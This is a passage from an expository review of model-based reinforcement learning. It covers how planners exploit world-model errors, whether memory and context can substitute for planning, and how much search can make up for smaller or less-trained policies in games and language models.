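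Further training inside a poor world model can lower an agent's score instead of making up for the model's errors. Suppose a full agent scores 90, a poor model lowers the score to 40, and further training inside that model lowers it to 30. The recovered fraction is (30 − 40)/(90 − 40), or −0.2.

A planner can exploit a model's errors even when most of them are small. Suppose one plan is worth 0.8 and the model's estimate of it is correct. Many other plans are worth 0.5, and the model's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each of these estimates has about a 1 in 740 chance of exceeding 0.8. If the planner compares the best plan with 10 of the worse ones, it chooses a worse plan about 1 per cent of the time. With 100 worse plans, this rises to 13 per cent, and with 1,000 to 74 per cent. The average error is the same in each case,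 but a wider search is more likely to include a plan that the model greatly overestimates.

A planner can also go wrong if its model generates states that could never occur. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) used a small shooting game in which hitting the centre of a target earns 20 points. The model predicted each pixel from a small surrounding patch that was sometimes too small to include the bullet, so it generated impossible images of exploding targets. A reward function that is correct for every real image could still give these impossible ones any value. If it gives them 0, the planner won't value a good shot, and if it gives them too much, the planner may pursue a reward that doesn't exist.

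Talvitie's solution was to run the model and the environment side by side with the same actions, and train the reward predictor to give the model's flawed states the rewards that occurred in the environment. The reward predictor learned to make up for errors in the model's states, which sometimes led to good planning where a reward function that was perfect in real states failed badly.

Song and Lee (2026) introduced a new way of rounding for low-precision world models. Like Ha and Schmidhuber's higher temperature, it changed the model's errors but not the planner's goal. Models trained for control have a similar weakness. Nikishin and colleagues found that their model could lead to overestimated Q-values, and that a second Q-network was important for preventing this.

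During long simulations, a model makes each prediction from its own earlier predictions, so its errors can grow even if no policy exploits them. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in their survey *World Models*, still list these compounding errors among the field's persistent problems. For example, *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) tested whether models could redraw a room on a return visit from a stored record of earlier frames. All four models benefited from the record when the frames were real. When the record contained the models' own predictions, those that used sliding-window attention in their lower layers lost almost all of the benefit. The test scored only the accuracy of the redrawn room, so there was no reward for a policy to exploit.

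### What decides between protection and exploitation

The policy protects the planner in MuZero, but it exploited the model in the fireball game. An inequality from Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues (2021), in *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, helps to explain the difference. When an agent changes its policy to do better in its model,

real improvement ≥ improvement in the model − error for the new policy − error for the old policy.

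Each error is the gap between a policy's score in the model and its score in reality. Suppose the model predicts that the new policy will score 30 points higher than the old one, and its score for the old policy is wrong by 5. If its score for the new policy is wrong by at most 10, the agent gains at least 15 points in reality. If that error could be 60, the inequality no longer guarantees a gain, and the agent may get worse.

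The agent usually has real data about its old policy, so the main danger is the model's error in predicting how the new one will perform. A policy prior limits this error by keeping the search close to familiar behaviour, and a short horizon limits it by giving errors less time to accumulate. In the fireball game, the policy could move any distance from the training data if that raised its score in the model.

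Fresh experience can also correct the model. An agent that retrains its model on data gathered with its new policy will collect data in the states where the model's errors affected its choices. A policy trained entirely inside a fixed model gets no such correction. But new data can't fully repair a model that is too small, because fixing one error may cause another. Such a model has to leave something out, and training it for control helps ensure that what it leaves out doesn't harm the agent's performance.

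Stored experience can reduce the error for the old policy as well. Fröhlich and colleagues combined each model prediction with a recorded transition:

new prediction = recorded next state + (model's prediction for the new state and action − model's prediction for the recorded ones).

For example, suppose that a cart moved to position 12, but the model predicts 11 for the same action. For a slightly different action, the model predicts 11.5. The corrected prediction is 12 + (11.5 − 11), or 12.5. If the agent repeats the recorded action from the same state, the model's error cancels. This correction improved existing model-based methods in simulated robot tasks, especially the harder ones.

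Researchers can test which outcome applies to a given agent by increasing the planner's search and measuring the score in the real environment. More search helped the low-precision agents in the Wall experiment and slightly harmed Hamrick and colleagues' MuZero agents. If the score falls, repeating the test with an exact simulator helps show whether model errors caused the drop.

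## Can memory or context do the work of looking ahead?

A robot that has already walked both corridors of a maze doesn't need to simulate them, because it can remember that the left one was shorter. It can also use memory to recognize which of several familiar mazes it is in, and then follow the habits it learned there. If the robot does simulate both corridors, it needs memory to hold the step count for the first while it counts the second. Memory can therefore replace a planner in the first two cases, at least in familiar situations, while in the third it supports the planner.

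### Repeating what worked

Episodic control is the simplest way to act from memory. When a series of actions leads to a good reward, the agent stores the series and repeats it the next time it reaches one of the states along the way. Lengyel and Dayan (2007), in *Hippocampal Contributions to Control*, argued that episodic control can outperform planning when the agent has little experience.

Lengyel and Dayan's argument depends on the errors that planning introduces. A planner with limited working memory has to skip some possible futures, so its estimates of action values become noisy. They studied this in randomly generated decision trees. In one example, each decision offers four actions, and each action can lead to any of three states. Two consecutive decisions produce 12 × 12 = 144 possible paths, and six would produce nearly 3 million.

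The noise is most harmful early in learning. With little data, the planner's value estimates for different actions are close together, so a small error can change which action ranks highest. Suppose that planning adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 to the value of each of two actions. The planner then picks the worse action about 8 per cent of the time if the values differ by 2, and about 36 per cent of the time if they differ by 0.5.

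An episodic controller doesn't search, so it avoids the noise that search introduces. Lengyel and Dayan's version stored a sequence whenever its reward was larger than the agent expected. If several sequences passed through the same state, the agent followed the one with the highest reward. In simulations, this controller did better than a noisy planner early in learning, and its advantage lasted longer when each action could lead to more states.

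Lengyel and Dayan set the noise level by hand, so their simulations show that episodic control can perform better, but not how often it does. Its performance also hardly improved with more experience, because it relies on single outcomes that may have been lucky. Suppose one door always gives a reward of 0.6, while another gives 1 a fifth of the time and otherwise nothing. The second door is worth only 0.2 on average, but an agent using episodic control that once received 1 there will keep going back.

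An agent might therefore do best to use episodic control at first, planning after moderate experience, and cached values after extensive experience. If the environment is complex and the planner is noisy, the planning period may be short.

### Replaying experience instead of simulating it

An agent can also train its value function on its record of past transitions, a method called experience replay. In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) asked when a learned world model would be more useful than this record.

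In a deterministic world, a model used only for states and actions the agent has already experienced can at best reproduce the recorded outcomes. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore expected replaying the recorded experience to work at least as well as using the model this way.

A test on 26 Atari games compared a model-based agent, SimPLe, with a replay agent, Rainbow DQN. SimPLe learned to predict the screen images and trained its policy only on data from that model. Rainbow is model-free and learns action values. SimPLe played each game for 102,400 steps, or about two hours, and drew 15.2 million samples from its model. Rainbow played for 100,000 steps and drew 3.2 million samples from its record of past play. Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and was about 25 per cent ahead by the end. It scored higher than SimPLe in 17 of the 26 games.

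SimPLe's developers had also compared their agent with Rainbow, but Rainbow learned much more slowly with its usual settings, which suit 50 million steps of play. van Hasselt and colleagues let it start replaying after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000, and included the real rewards from 20 steps instead of 3 in its training targets. The two agents still differ in more than the source of their training data, so the result shows that an agent could reach this level without a learned model, but not that replay always provides better data.

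Training on a model's predictions can also make learning unstable. In an example from the same paper, an agent gives two states the values w and 2w. All rewards are zero, so the correct w is 0. Suppose that each state is equally likely to come next, whichever state the agent is in. The average next value is then 1.5w, and with γ = 0.99 the training target for both states is 1.485w. For positive w, updating the first state raises w, because the target is higher than the estimate. Updating the second lowers it. If a share d of the updates is for the first state, the average change in w is proportional to

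[0.485 d − 1.03 (1 − d)] w.

When d = 0.5, the expression in brackets is negative and w shrinks to 0, but when d = 0.9, it is positive and w grows without limit. This instability can arise when the states the agent updates don't match those that its model's transitions lead to. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that for simple linear value functions, replay avoids this problem if the record contains whole episodes and the agent samples it evenly. SimPLe was evidently stable enough to learn, so the instability isn't inevitable.

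A model still has advantages when the agent needs information that isn't in its record of past experience. The agent may be in a state it has never visited, and even in a familiar state, the record doesn't show what untried actions would have done. Van Hasselt and colleagues had an agent in a four-room maze search forward with a learned model before each move, and it needed fewer steps when it searched deeper. Model errors can do less harm when the agent uses the model to choose actions than when it trains on the model's predictions. If the model predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist, the agent tries it and collects the data that corrects the model.

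The model can also run backwards, predicting which state and action could have led to a given state. Its errors then tend to change the values of imaginary states instead of real ones. In the maze, the agent learned faster with backward simulation than with forward simulation. When nothing in the maze was random, backward simulation did about as well as replay early in training and slightly worse later.

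Replay can therefore replace much of background planning, but it is a poor substitute for decision-time planning. Its storage also grows with every transition it keeps, whereas a model's size can stay fixed.

### Identifying the physics

Memory can also help an agent find out what situation it is in. OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) trained a policy in simulation to turn a block to a series of target orientations with a five-fingered robot hand. Physical properties such as the block's size varied randomly during training, so the policy had to work under different conditions. Earlier planning methods for such hands needed exact models of the hand and the object.

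The policy was a recurrent network, so it could use the first few seconds of handling a block to adjust to it. After five seconds in simulation, the network's internal state revealed whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80 per cent of cases. The researchers also trained versions without memory and tested all of them on the real hand, counting successful rotations in a row up to a limit of 50:

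| Policy | Value function | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | With memory | 13 | 18.8 |
| Without memory | With memory | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Without memory | Without memory | 3 | 4.6 |

These figures are rough, because each row comes from ten trials and the best policy's results ranged from 1 to 50. The researchers also tested the policies at different times on a robot that often broke. Still, giving memory to the value function made almost no difference when the policy had none. The value function guides training but doesn't choose actions, so it couldn't make up for the policy's lack of memory.

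When the simulated physics didn't vary, a policy without memory learned just as quickly and performed as well in simulation as one with memory. The policy therefore apparently needed memory only to adjust to an unknown block. Training without variation wasn't a usable alternative, because the resulting policy had a median of zero rotations on the real hand.

*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) found a similar pattern in a task where a robot pushes an object. A recurrent policy learned faster and succeeded more often than one that saw only the current state. A feedforward policy that also received recent history did about as well as the recurrent one in simulation but adapted less well to the real robot.

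The experiments show that memory can replace the advance knowledge of the physics that a planner would need. Neither included a planner for comparison, so they don't show that memory can replace the planner's search.

### Choices that look planned

Neuroscientists use the two-step task to find out whether a person or an animal plans. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a simplified version in which the subject chooses between actions A and B. Action A leads to state a 80 per cent of the time and to state b otherwise, and action B does the reverse. One state gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent of the time, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials.

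Suppose the subject chooses A, ends up in b by the rare route, and receives a reward. A simple model-free learner credits A and is likely to choose it again. A planner credits state b, which it can reach more reliably by choosing B. If both states have an estimated value of 0.5, and each estimate moves halfway towards the latest outcome, the value of b rises to 0.75. The planner then calculates

Q(A) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55
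Q(B) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.70

and favours B. The model-free learner raises its value for A from 0.5 to 0.75, leaves B at 0.5, and favours A.

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) used a model-free method to train a recurrent network on a version of this task. The network received its last action and reward as input at each step. The researchers then froze its weights, so it could adapt only through its internal state. The network made the choices expected of a planner, and its errors in predicting reward closely matched those of a model-based learner (r² = 0.89) but not those of a model-free one.

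The network had learned a way of learning, which Wang and colleagues call meta-reinforcement learning. They found the same effect in other tasks. When the network had to choose between two options with unknown chances of reward, it tried both and settled on the better one. It settled faster if the two chances had always added up to 1 during training, because each result then gave evidence about both options. In another task, a new pair of objects appeared every six trials, and only one of the two gave a reward. Only 14 of 50 training runs produced a network that learned which object to choose after a single trial.

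However, Akam and colleagues had shown three years earlier that planner-like choices in the two-step task don't require planning. They built an agent that learned, without a model, to choose its next action from the last trial's result:

| Last trial | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Reward in a | A |
| No reward in a | B |
| Reward in b | B |
| No reward in b | A |

This agent never predicts where A or B will lead, yet after it chooses A, lands in b and gets a reward, it switches to B as a planner would. Unlike a planner, it bases its choice only on the last trial. Wang and colleagues' network used several past trials, so it wasn't following this simple rule.

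A second agent from Akam and colleagues is harder to rule out. It estimates which state is currently the good one and makes a fixed choice for each one. If it starts undecided, one reward in b raises its confidence that b is the good state to 80 per cent, and a second raises it to about 94 per cent, allowing for a 2 per cent chance that the good state changes between trials. As its confidence builds over several trials, its choices look much like a planner's. Its success rate was also about the same as the planner's 64.9 per cent, while the simple model-free learner's was 59.4 per cent.

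Akam and colleagues could distinguish this agent from the planner by fitting a model of each to their choices, but they used ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials, whereas people typically do about 200. Planning also had no advantage in the original version of the task, where the simple model-free learner was rewarded on 55.8 per cent of trials and the planner on 55.7 per cent. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also showed no benefit from planning in that version.

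In the conference abstract *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Li and Mattar (2022) tested whether planning or tracking the good state better explains how recurrent networks behave. Both explanations fitted the networks' overall behaviour well, but only tracking agreed with their choice probabilities from trial to trial, and the agreement improved with training. Such networks have therefore probably learned to infer a hidden fact and respond to it, without simulating the results of their actions.

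One remedy is to swap the transitions occasionally, so that A starts leading mostly to b. The agent must then know both which state is good and which action currently leads there. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* used this version of the task to prevent habits that imitate planning. A fixed rule could still work if the agent tracked four hidden situations instead of two, but it would be harder to learn.

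### Maps in the memory of a blind agent

Memory can also record the layout of a place in some detail. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents were blind and received only the goal's position and their own position and heading. They could move forward by 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees or stop. The policy was an ordinary recurrent network with no built-in map or planner, and its reward came from progress towards the goal and from reaching it.

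In unfamiliar houses, the agents reached the goal 95.1 per cent of the time. They scored 62.9 per cent for efficiency, which compares their routes with the shortest possible ones and counts failures as zero. A hand-written method that heads for the goal and follows any wall in its way scored 46 per cent for efficiency, even when the researchers told it which way to turn at each wall.

When the researchers limited a trained agent's memory to the current step, its success rate fell to nearly zero. Longer memories improved performance up to about 1,000 steps, in which the agent travels 89 metres on average. The researchers also trained agents with limited memory from the start so that the policy could adapt, but this didn't fully make up for the limit. Even with 256 steps, the longest memory they could train, these agents did worse than agents with unlimited memory.

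To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues gave an agent's final memory to a second blind agent and had it make the same trip. The second agent left out detours and took shortcuts through places the first agent hadn't visited. Its efficiency score was 85.0 per cent, 22 points higher than the first agent's. A second agent that started with an empty memory scored about 13 points lower than the one given the memory, so the stored information explains about 13 of the 22 points. Some other difference between the first and second agents' set-ups must explain the rest. The memory was just as useful for the return trip.

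A separate network could also draw a map of the open floor from the agent's memory. These maps overlapped with the real floor plan by 32.5 per cent on average, compared with 12.5 per cent when the memory came from an untrained network that had followed the same route. Positions on detours were harder to recover than others.

Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of such maps in agents with a depth camera, and they suspect that sight allows simpler solutions. If so, the agents with restricted senses compensated by relying more on memory.

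The map reduces the need to explore, but the agent still has to turn it into a route. The second agent's shortcuts could come from simulating possible paths or from a policy that has learned to choose a direction directly from the map.

### Holding intermediate results

Planners need memory too, because they have to keep track of partial results. With five actions at each step, a ten-step planner has nearly 10 million sequences to compare. If it tries them one at a time, it needs to remember only the current sequence and the best one found. But many sequences pass through the same squares, so it repeats a great deal of work. If the maze has only 100 squares, the planner can instead work out the best return it can get from each square with h steps left:

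V_h(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ V_{h−1}(s′)].

For each h from 1 to 10, the planner evaluates five actions on each of 100 squares, for a total of 5,000 evaluations. At each stage, it needs to store only the 100 values from the previous stage. This small memory saves almost all of the computation, but the planner still needs a world model to supply the rewards and next states.

The recurrent networks that play Sokoban also carry unfinished routes from one move to the next, and pacing gives them more time to complete these routes.

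A language model can use its context in the same way. The context is the text the model uses to choose the next token, including its instructions, earlier observations and anything it has already written. A model choosing between two corridors might first write that the left one takes 15 steps and the right one 17, so both numbers are in its input when it compares them. Without these notes, it would have to count the steps in both corridors and compare them as it produced the answer. Proofs that written reasoning extends what a transformer can compute give this difference a theoretical basis.

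The context can also serve the other two functions of memory. It may contain a solution to the same maze, which the model can copy, or a series of actions and rewards from which the model can infer which kind of maze it is in. Researchers call it in-context reinforcement learning when a model's choices improve in this way while its weights stay fixed. Wang and colleagues' network did the same using its internal state instead of a written record.

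A higher score with a longer context therefore doesn't show that the model is planning. An experimenter can separate the explanations by changing one use of the context at a time:

- Removing past solutions while leaving room for written reasoning shows how much the model depends on copying.
- Keeping the past observations but preventing written reasoning shows how much it depends on intermediate results.
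- Changing a written result, such as the left corridor's 15 steps to 19, shows whether the model uses it. If the model still chooses left, the written number probably didn't determine its choice.

The last test is needed because a model could write down the numbers without using them and choose a corridor by habit. The edits to the plans inside the Sokoban networks were needed for a similar reason.

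Stored results can also preserve mistakes, as they did for some of the world models that redrew a room from their own earlier predictions. If a language model miscounts the left corridor, its later reasoning may start from the wrong number. A longer context lets a planner keep more intermediate results, but doesn't make them correct.

### New goals, changed rewards and unfamiliar situations

Outcome devaluation is a standard psychological test for behaviour that depends on old rewards. As Akam and colleagues describe it, an animal learns to press one lever for one flavour of food and a second lever for another. The experimenters then pair one food with illness, away from the levers, and test the animal without giving it any food. An animal that predicts what each lever produces will avoid the lever for the devalued food, but one that relies on cached values will press both levers as before,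 because pressing has never had a bad result.

An episodic controller could pass this test. Lengyel and Dayan point out that a stored episode includes its outcome, so the agent can recall which food the lever gave and decide not to repeat the episode. But if its goal becomes a food it has never obtained, it has no episode to repeat. Replay has a similar limit. An engineer can replace the old rewards in the record with new ones and retrain the agent, but the record still contains only the transitions the agent experienced. A planner with an accurate world model can use the new reward at its next decision.

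Memory is also less useful when the situation is new. OpenAI's hand needed further training before it could turn an eight-sided prism, and even then its median was only 5 rotations, compared with 13 for the block. With a sphere, it never achieved more than a few rotations in a row. The researchers suggest this was because they hadn't varied the physics of rolling during training. If so, the policy had no learned response to select, however well it remembered the sphere's recent motion.

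The blind navigation agents show the difference between recalling an answer and computing one from stored information. Wijmans and colleagues trained one agent in a single house, with the same coordinates every time. It memorised the shortest paths and reached every goal in that house, but none in new houses. The agents trained in many houses had to gather information during each trip. A second agent given the memory of one of these agents could travel in the opposite direction and take shortcuts that the original agent had never tried. The memory didn't contain those routes ready-made, so the second agent had to work them out from the layout.

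An experimenter can use the same distinction to test other agents by asking for something the agent has never done but that follows from what it has stored, such as a route that joins parts of two earlier trips. An agent that can only repeat its earlier trips will fail, while one that combines them has done part of what a planner does, even if it was built without one. If the route depends on a door the agent has never seen, neither memory nor a planner with a model learned from the same trips can reliably find the route.

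## How much search makes up for a smaller or less trained policy?

Training a larger policy network for longer takes more computation once, before a game-playing agent starts to play, while searching for longer takes more computation at every move. If a weak network with a long search plays as well as a strong network with a short one, training computation and search computation can replace each other. The exchange rate is how much of one is needed to replace a given amount of the other without changing performance.

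To measure how much search makes up for less training, an experimenter trains agents with different amounts of computation and tests each one with searches of different lengths. Each combination is a point on a graph, with training on the horizontal axis and search on the vertical. A curve of equal performance connects the points with the same score. Both axes usually have logarithmic scales, so if the curve is a straight, sloping line, each tenfold increase in training allows the same proportional cut in search. If it bends, the size of that cut depends on how much training the agent starts with. Where the curve is vertical, extra search can't make up for less training.

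### Training and search in Hex

Jones (2021) drew such curves for Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 agents on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, with networks ranging from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the agents at different points in training and calculated their Elo ratings from about 700 million games between snapshots. The strongest agents matched MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of up to 9 × 9.

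Every agent searched 64 nodes per move during training, where a node is one position in the search tree. For the final comparison on the 9 × 9 board, Jones varied this number between 1 and 512. To reach a given rating, an agent trained with ten times as much compute needed about one-fifteenth as much compute at test time, down to the minimum of a single-node search.

Suppose that an agent needs 450 nodes per move to reach a certain rating, and that its network stays the same size, so the number of nodes measures the cost of a move. With 10 times the training, it needs 450/15 = 30 nodes. With 100 times the training, it needs 30/15 = 2. Two factors of ten in training have replaced a factor of 225 in search. A third would call for about a seventh of a node, so the saving stops there. In the other direction, an agent with a hundredth of the training needs 225 times the search. If T is training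 compute and S is test-time compute, the curve is

S · T^1.18 = constant,

because 10^1.18 is about 15. Ten times as much search therefore replaces about seven times as much training.

These ratios don't show how much the absolute amounts of computation differ. A network that can play perfectly on the 9 × 9 board needs about 500,000 arithmetic operations per position, so cutting the search from 450 nodes to 30 saves about 210 million operations per move. If the tenfold increase took training from 10^15 operations to 10^16, the agent would have to make about 43 million moves to save as many operations as the extra training used. An agent that plays only a few games would use far less computation overall by searching more instead of training more.

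Jones was surprised that a search that takes so little compute could replace training so easily. Jones suggests this is because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play across all the positions that might arise.

### The S-shaped return to more search

The straight lines describe the best combinations from a large collection of agents. Jones found that any one network's rating follows an S-shaped curve as the search grows, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then leveling off.

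The way tree search works may explain this pattern. With only a few nodes, the search hardly gets beyond the moves the policy already prefers, so the agent plays much as it would without searching. With more nodes, it can find the replies that refute a move that looks good, and its play improves quickly. Eventually it either approaches perfect play, which no search can improve on, or is limited by errors in the network that would take far more nodes to correct. Jones didn't test these explanations separately.

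An engineer with a single trained network therefore can't rely on the 15-to-10 rate. A little more search may replace a lot of training on the steep part of the curve, but it replaces almost none on the flat parts. To stay on the straight line, the engineer has to change both the network and the search.

Hex also favours search because the search uses the game's exact rules. MuZero, which has to learn its model, gained little from longer searches outside board games.

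### A small network with a tree search in Sokoban

Guez and colleagues compare a large network without search to a small network with search on hard Sokoban levels. To select the levels, they trained a DRC(3,3) on easy and medium levels until it solved about 85 per cent, then kept 3,332 medium levels that it had failed ten times. A DRC(9,1), which has nine separate layers, solved 80 per cent of the hard levels without search in less than 48 minutes, an average of under a second per level. A one-layer DRC(1,1) guiding Levin tree search solved 94 per cent but took 10 hours, an average of about 11 seconds per level.

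In Levin tree search, a modest improvement in the policy can replace a large amount of search. The algorithm divides each position's depth by the probability that the policy would reach it, and explores the positions with the lowest values first. To find a solution of d moves that the policy would play with probability π, it explores at most about d/π positions. If the policy gives each correct move in a 30-move solution a probability of 0.9, then π is about 0.04 and the limit is about 700 positions. If the probability is 0.7 per move, the limit is about 1.3 million.

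The Sokoban result suggests that a small network can make up for its size with at least 12 times as much computing time. But because the two systems reached different scores, the result doesn't establish how much extra time makes up for a given reduction in size. It doesn't show how long the small network would have needed to reach 80 per cent, or whether the large one could have reached 94 per cent with a short search. Running time also depends on the hardware and the program's efficiency.

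The two systems also differ in other ways. Levin tree search has an exact simulator, so it can try pushing a box into a corner, detect that the level is lost and go back. The large network gets only one attempt at each level, so the same mistake would lose it the level. The levels may also favour search, because a similar network had failed to solve them. A controlled test would give both networks the same search program, vary the search budget and compare how much each network needs to solve the same number of levels.

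### Network size in Connect Four and Pentago

Jones's measure of training compute combines network size with length of training. Neumann and Gros (2022) separated the two in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. They trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each turn. The hidden layers had between 4 and 256 neurons, and every agent used up to 300 simulations per move.

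When training was long enough not to hold the agents back, playing strength rose as a power of the number of parameters, N. The expected score of agent i against agent j was

1 / (1 + (N_j / N_i)^α),

with a draw counting as half a win. The exponent α was 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago. An agent with twice as many parameters as its opponent should therefore score about 65 per cent, and one with ten times as many about 88 per cent. For training compute, with the best network size at each budget, the exponent was 0.55 in both games, so ten times the compute gives a score of about 78 per cent. The trends ended only when the agents came close to perfect play.

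Neumann and Gros calculate that Jones's Hex results correspond to an exponent of about 1.3, which would give a score of about 95 per cent for ten times the compute. They don't know why Hex is so different, although Jones varied the networks' depth as well as their width. Extra training evidently helps more in some games than in others, so the amount of search needed to make up for less training may also vary between games.

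In an appendix, they also traded size directly against search by giving fully trained Connect Four agents a fixed amount of computation per move. A network that took ten times as much to run therefore got a tenth as many simulations. Among the smaller networks, the larger ones still won, even though some of their opponents searched up to a hundred times as much. Strength rose less steeply with size than when every agent had 300 simulations, so the extra search made up for part of the difference in size, but not all of it.

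For a given amount of time per move, the best agent has a network of intermediate size. The largest networks took so long to evaluate that the search could run only a few simulations. The best size was larger when the agent had more time per move, so a designer with more time should use some of it to run a larger network.

### Sampling and reasoning in language models

A language model answering a mathematics question acts as a policy because it assigns probabilities to possible next steps. With extra computation, it can write several answers and pick one, extend the most promising partial answers, or reason longer before answering. Each of these methods does part of what a search does. Picking an answer also requires an evaluator, often called a verifier, which serves as the value function.

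*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. It compared this model, using extra computation on each question, with a model about 14 times as large that gave a single answer. One method of using the extra computation had a verifier score each step of a solution by estimating how likely the model was to reach the right answer from there. In the other, the model revised its own answers. Both methods needed special training, because just asking the model to check or correct itself worked poorly.

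To compare the models fairly, the researchers matched their total computation. Training a model with N parameters on D_train tokens takes about 6 · N · D_train operations, and generating D_use tokens takes about 2 · N · D_use. Making the model M times as large multiplies both costs by M. If the small model is to use up the same total, it can multiply its computation per question by

M + 3 (M − 1) · D_train / D_use.

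The allowance depends on how much people will use the model. With M = 14, the formula gives:

| Tokens generated in use per training token | Small model's allowance per question |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

If the small model answers only a few questions, its developer can use all the compute saved on training to answer them. If it answers many, that compute is divided among so many questions that each gets little more than the factor of 14.

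Snell and colleagues found that the small model with extra computation generally outperformed the large model on easy and medium questions, or when the models were used lightly. The large model tended to do better on hard questions and under heavy use. Extra computation hardly helped the small model on the hardest fifth of questions.

The test favoured the small model in two ways. The large model didn't use any extra computation of its own, and the researchers didn't count the computation used to find out how difficult each question was, which took 2,048 sampled answers per question.

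### Recognising a correct answer

The simplest search is to sample k answers independently. If each is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one is correct is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 0.05 and k = 50, the chance that at least one answer is correct is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. But the agent has to submit one answer, so it succeeds 92 per cent of the time only if it can tell which answers are correct. If it picks one of the 50 at random, its chance of success is still 5 per cent.

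Most evaluators lie between these extremes. Suppose that an evaluator accepts every correct answer but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones, and that the agent picks at random among the accepted answers. The chance that a sample is accepted is q = p + (1 − p) · f, and the chance of success is

(p / q) · (1 − (1 − q)^k).

With p = 0.05, this gives:

| Evaluator | 1 sample | 10 samples | 50 samples | 200 samples |
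|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts no wrong answers | 5% | 40% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| Accepts 1% of wrong answers | 5% | 39% | 80% | 84% |
| Accepts 10% of wrong answers | 5% | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| Accepts everything | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

An evaluator that accepts one in ten wrong answers limits the agent to 34 per cent accuracy, however many samples it draws. If a larger model gets 50 per cent with one attempt, the small model can't match it without a better evaluator.

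The calculation assumes that the evaluator's mistakes are random. A search that follows an evaluator's scores step by step can do worse, because it selects steps that the evaluator overrates. Snell and colleagues saw this on easy questions, where a more intensive search lowered accuracy. Some of the solutions it found ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long. The planners that exploited errors in a world model failed in a similar way.

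Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, show that the benefit of search depends heavily on the evaluator, or verifier. With a suitable verifier and search method, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion that answered once, without search, on MATH-500, a set of 500 of these problems. With some other verifiers, search did worse than a majority vote among the sampled answers. On AIME24, a harder competition set, sampling more answers greatly raised the chance that at least one was correct, but the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only moderately. The small models could often produce a correct answer that the verifiers did not select.

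The winning system was also larger than the headline comparison suggests, because it included a verifier with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Even the smallest verifier was larger than the 1-billion-parameter model whose answers it judged.

### How often the policy proposes a good answer

Even a perfect evaluator can't choose an answer the policy never proposes. Suppose a large model solves each of two problems 30 per cent of the time, while a small model solves the first 5 per cent of the time and the second 0.1 per cent of the time. With a perfect evaluator, the small model needs 7 samples to match the large model on the first problem and 357 on the second. If the large model uses 14 times as much compute per answer, the small one needs half as much compute on the first problem and about 25 times as much on the second.

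How much search is needed to make up for a smaller model therefore depends on the difficulty of the problem, even when the models and the evaluator stay the same. This is why Snell and colleagues defined difficulty by how often the small model answered a question correctly. This measure predicted the benefit of extra computation better than the difficulty labels that came with the questions.

Searching step by step can also raise an agent's chances of success. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, only about one complete attempt in a thousand succeeds. An evaluator that recognises correct steps lets the model keep them and retry the others, so it needs about 20 attempted steps in all. Liu and colleagues found that step-by-step search worked better than choosing among complete answers for small models, but worse for large ones.

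*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, similarly concludes that more search can most plausibly make up for a smaller model on hard problems whose answers are easy to verify. It adds that a larger model may make better use of search, because its candidates are better and more varied. The strongest system may therefore need both a large model and search.

### How the unit of cost changes the rate

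A small model can match a large one but use more compute to do it. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, tested this with models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A larger model wrote two sets of training answers to the same questions, one with written reasoning and one without. The researchers trained one copy of each smaller model on each set, so the trained models differed only in size and in whether they had learned to reason at length.

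On open-ended mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model that reasoned scored 55.4, while a 14-billion-parameter model that didn't scored 53.6. But reasoning made answers 7 to 15 times as long, so even at seven times the length, the smaller model used about 1.5 times as much computation as the larger one (3 × 7 = 21, compared with 14). When Boizard and colleagues compared models at equal computation, the larger model without reasoning usually did as well or better. Reasoning was competitive mainly on open-ended questions, and only in models with at least about 7 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions about programming, a 3-billion-parameter model that reasoned used about ten times as much computation per answer as a 7-billion-parameter model with similar accuracy.

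Longer reasoning wasn't always useful, either. The reasoning behind wrong answers was 1.5 to 2 times as long as the reasoning behind correct ones, and small models often restated the problem or pursued approaches that didn't work.

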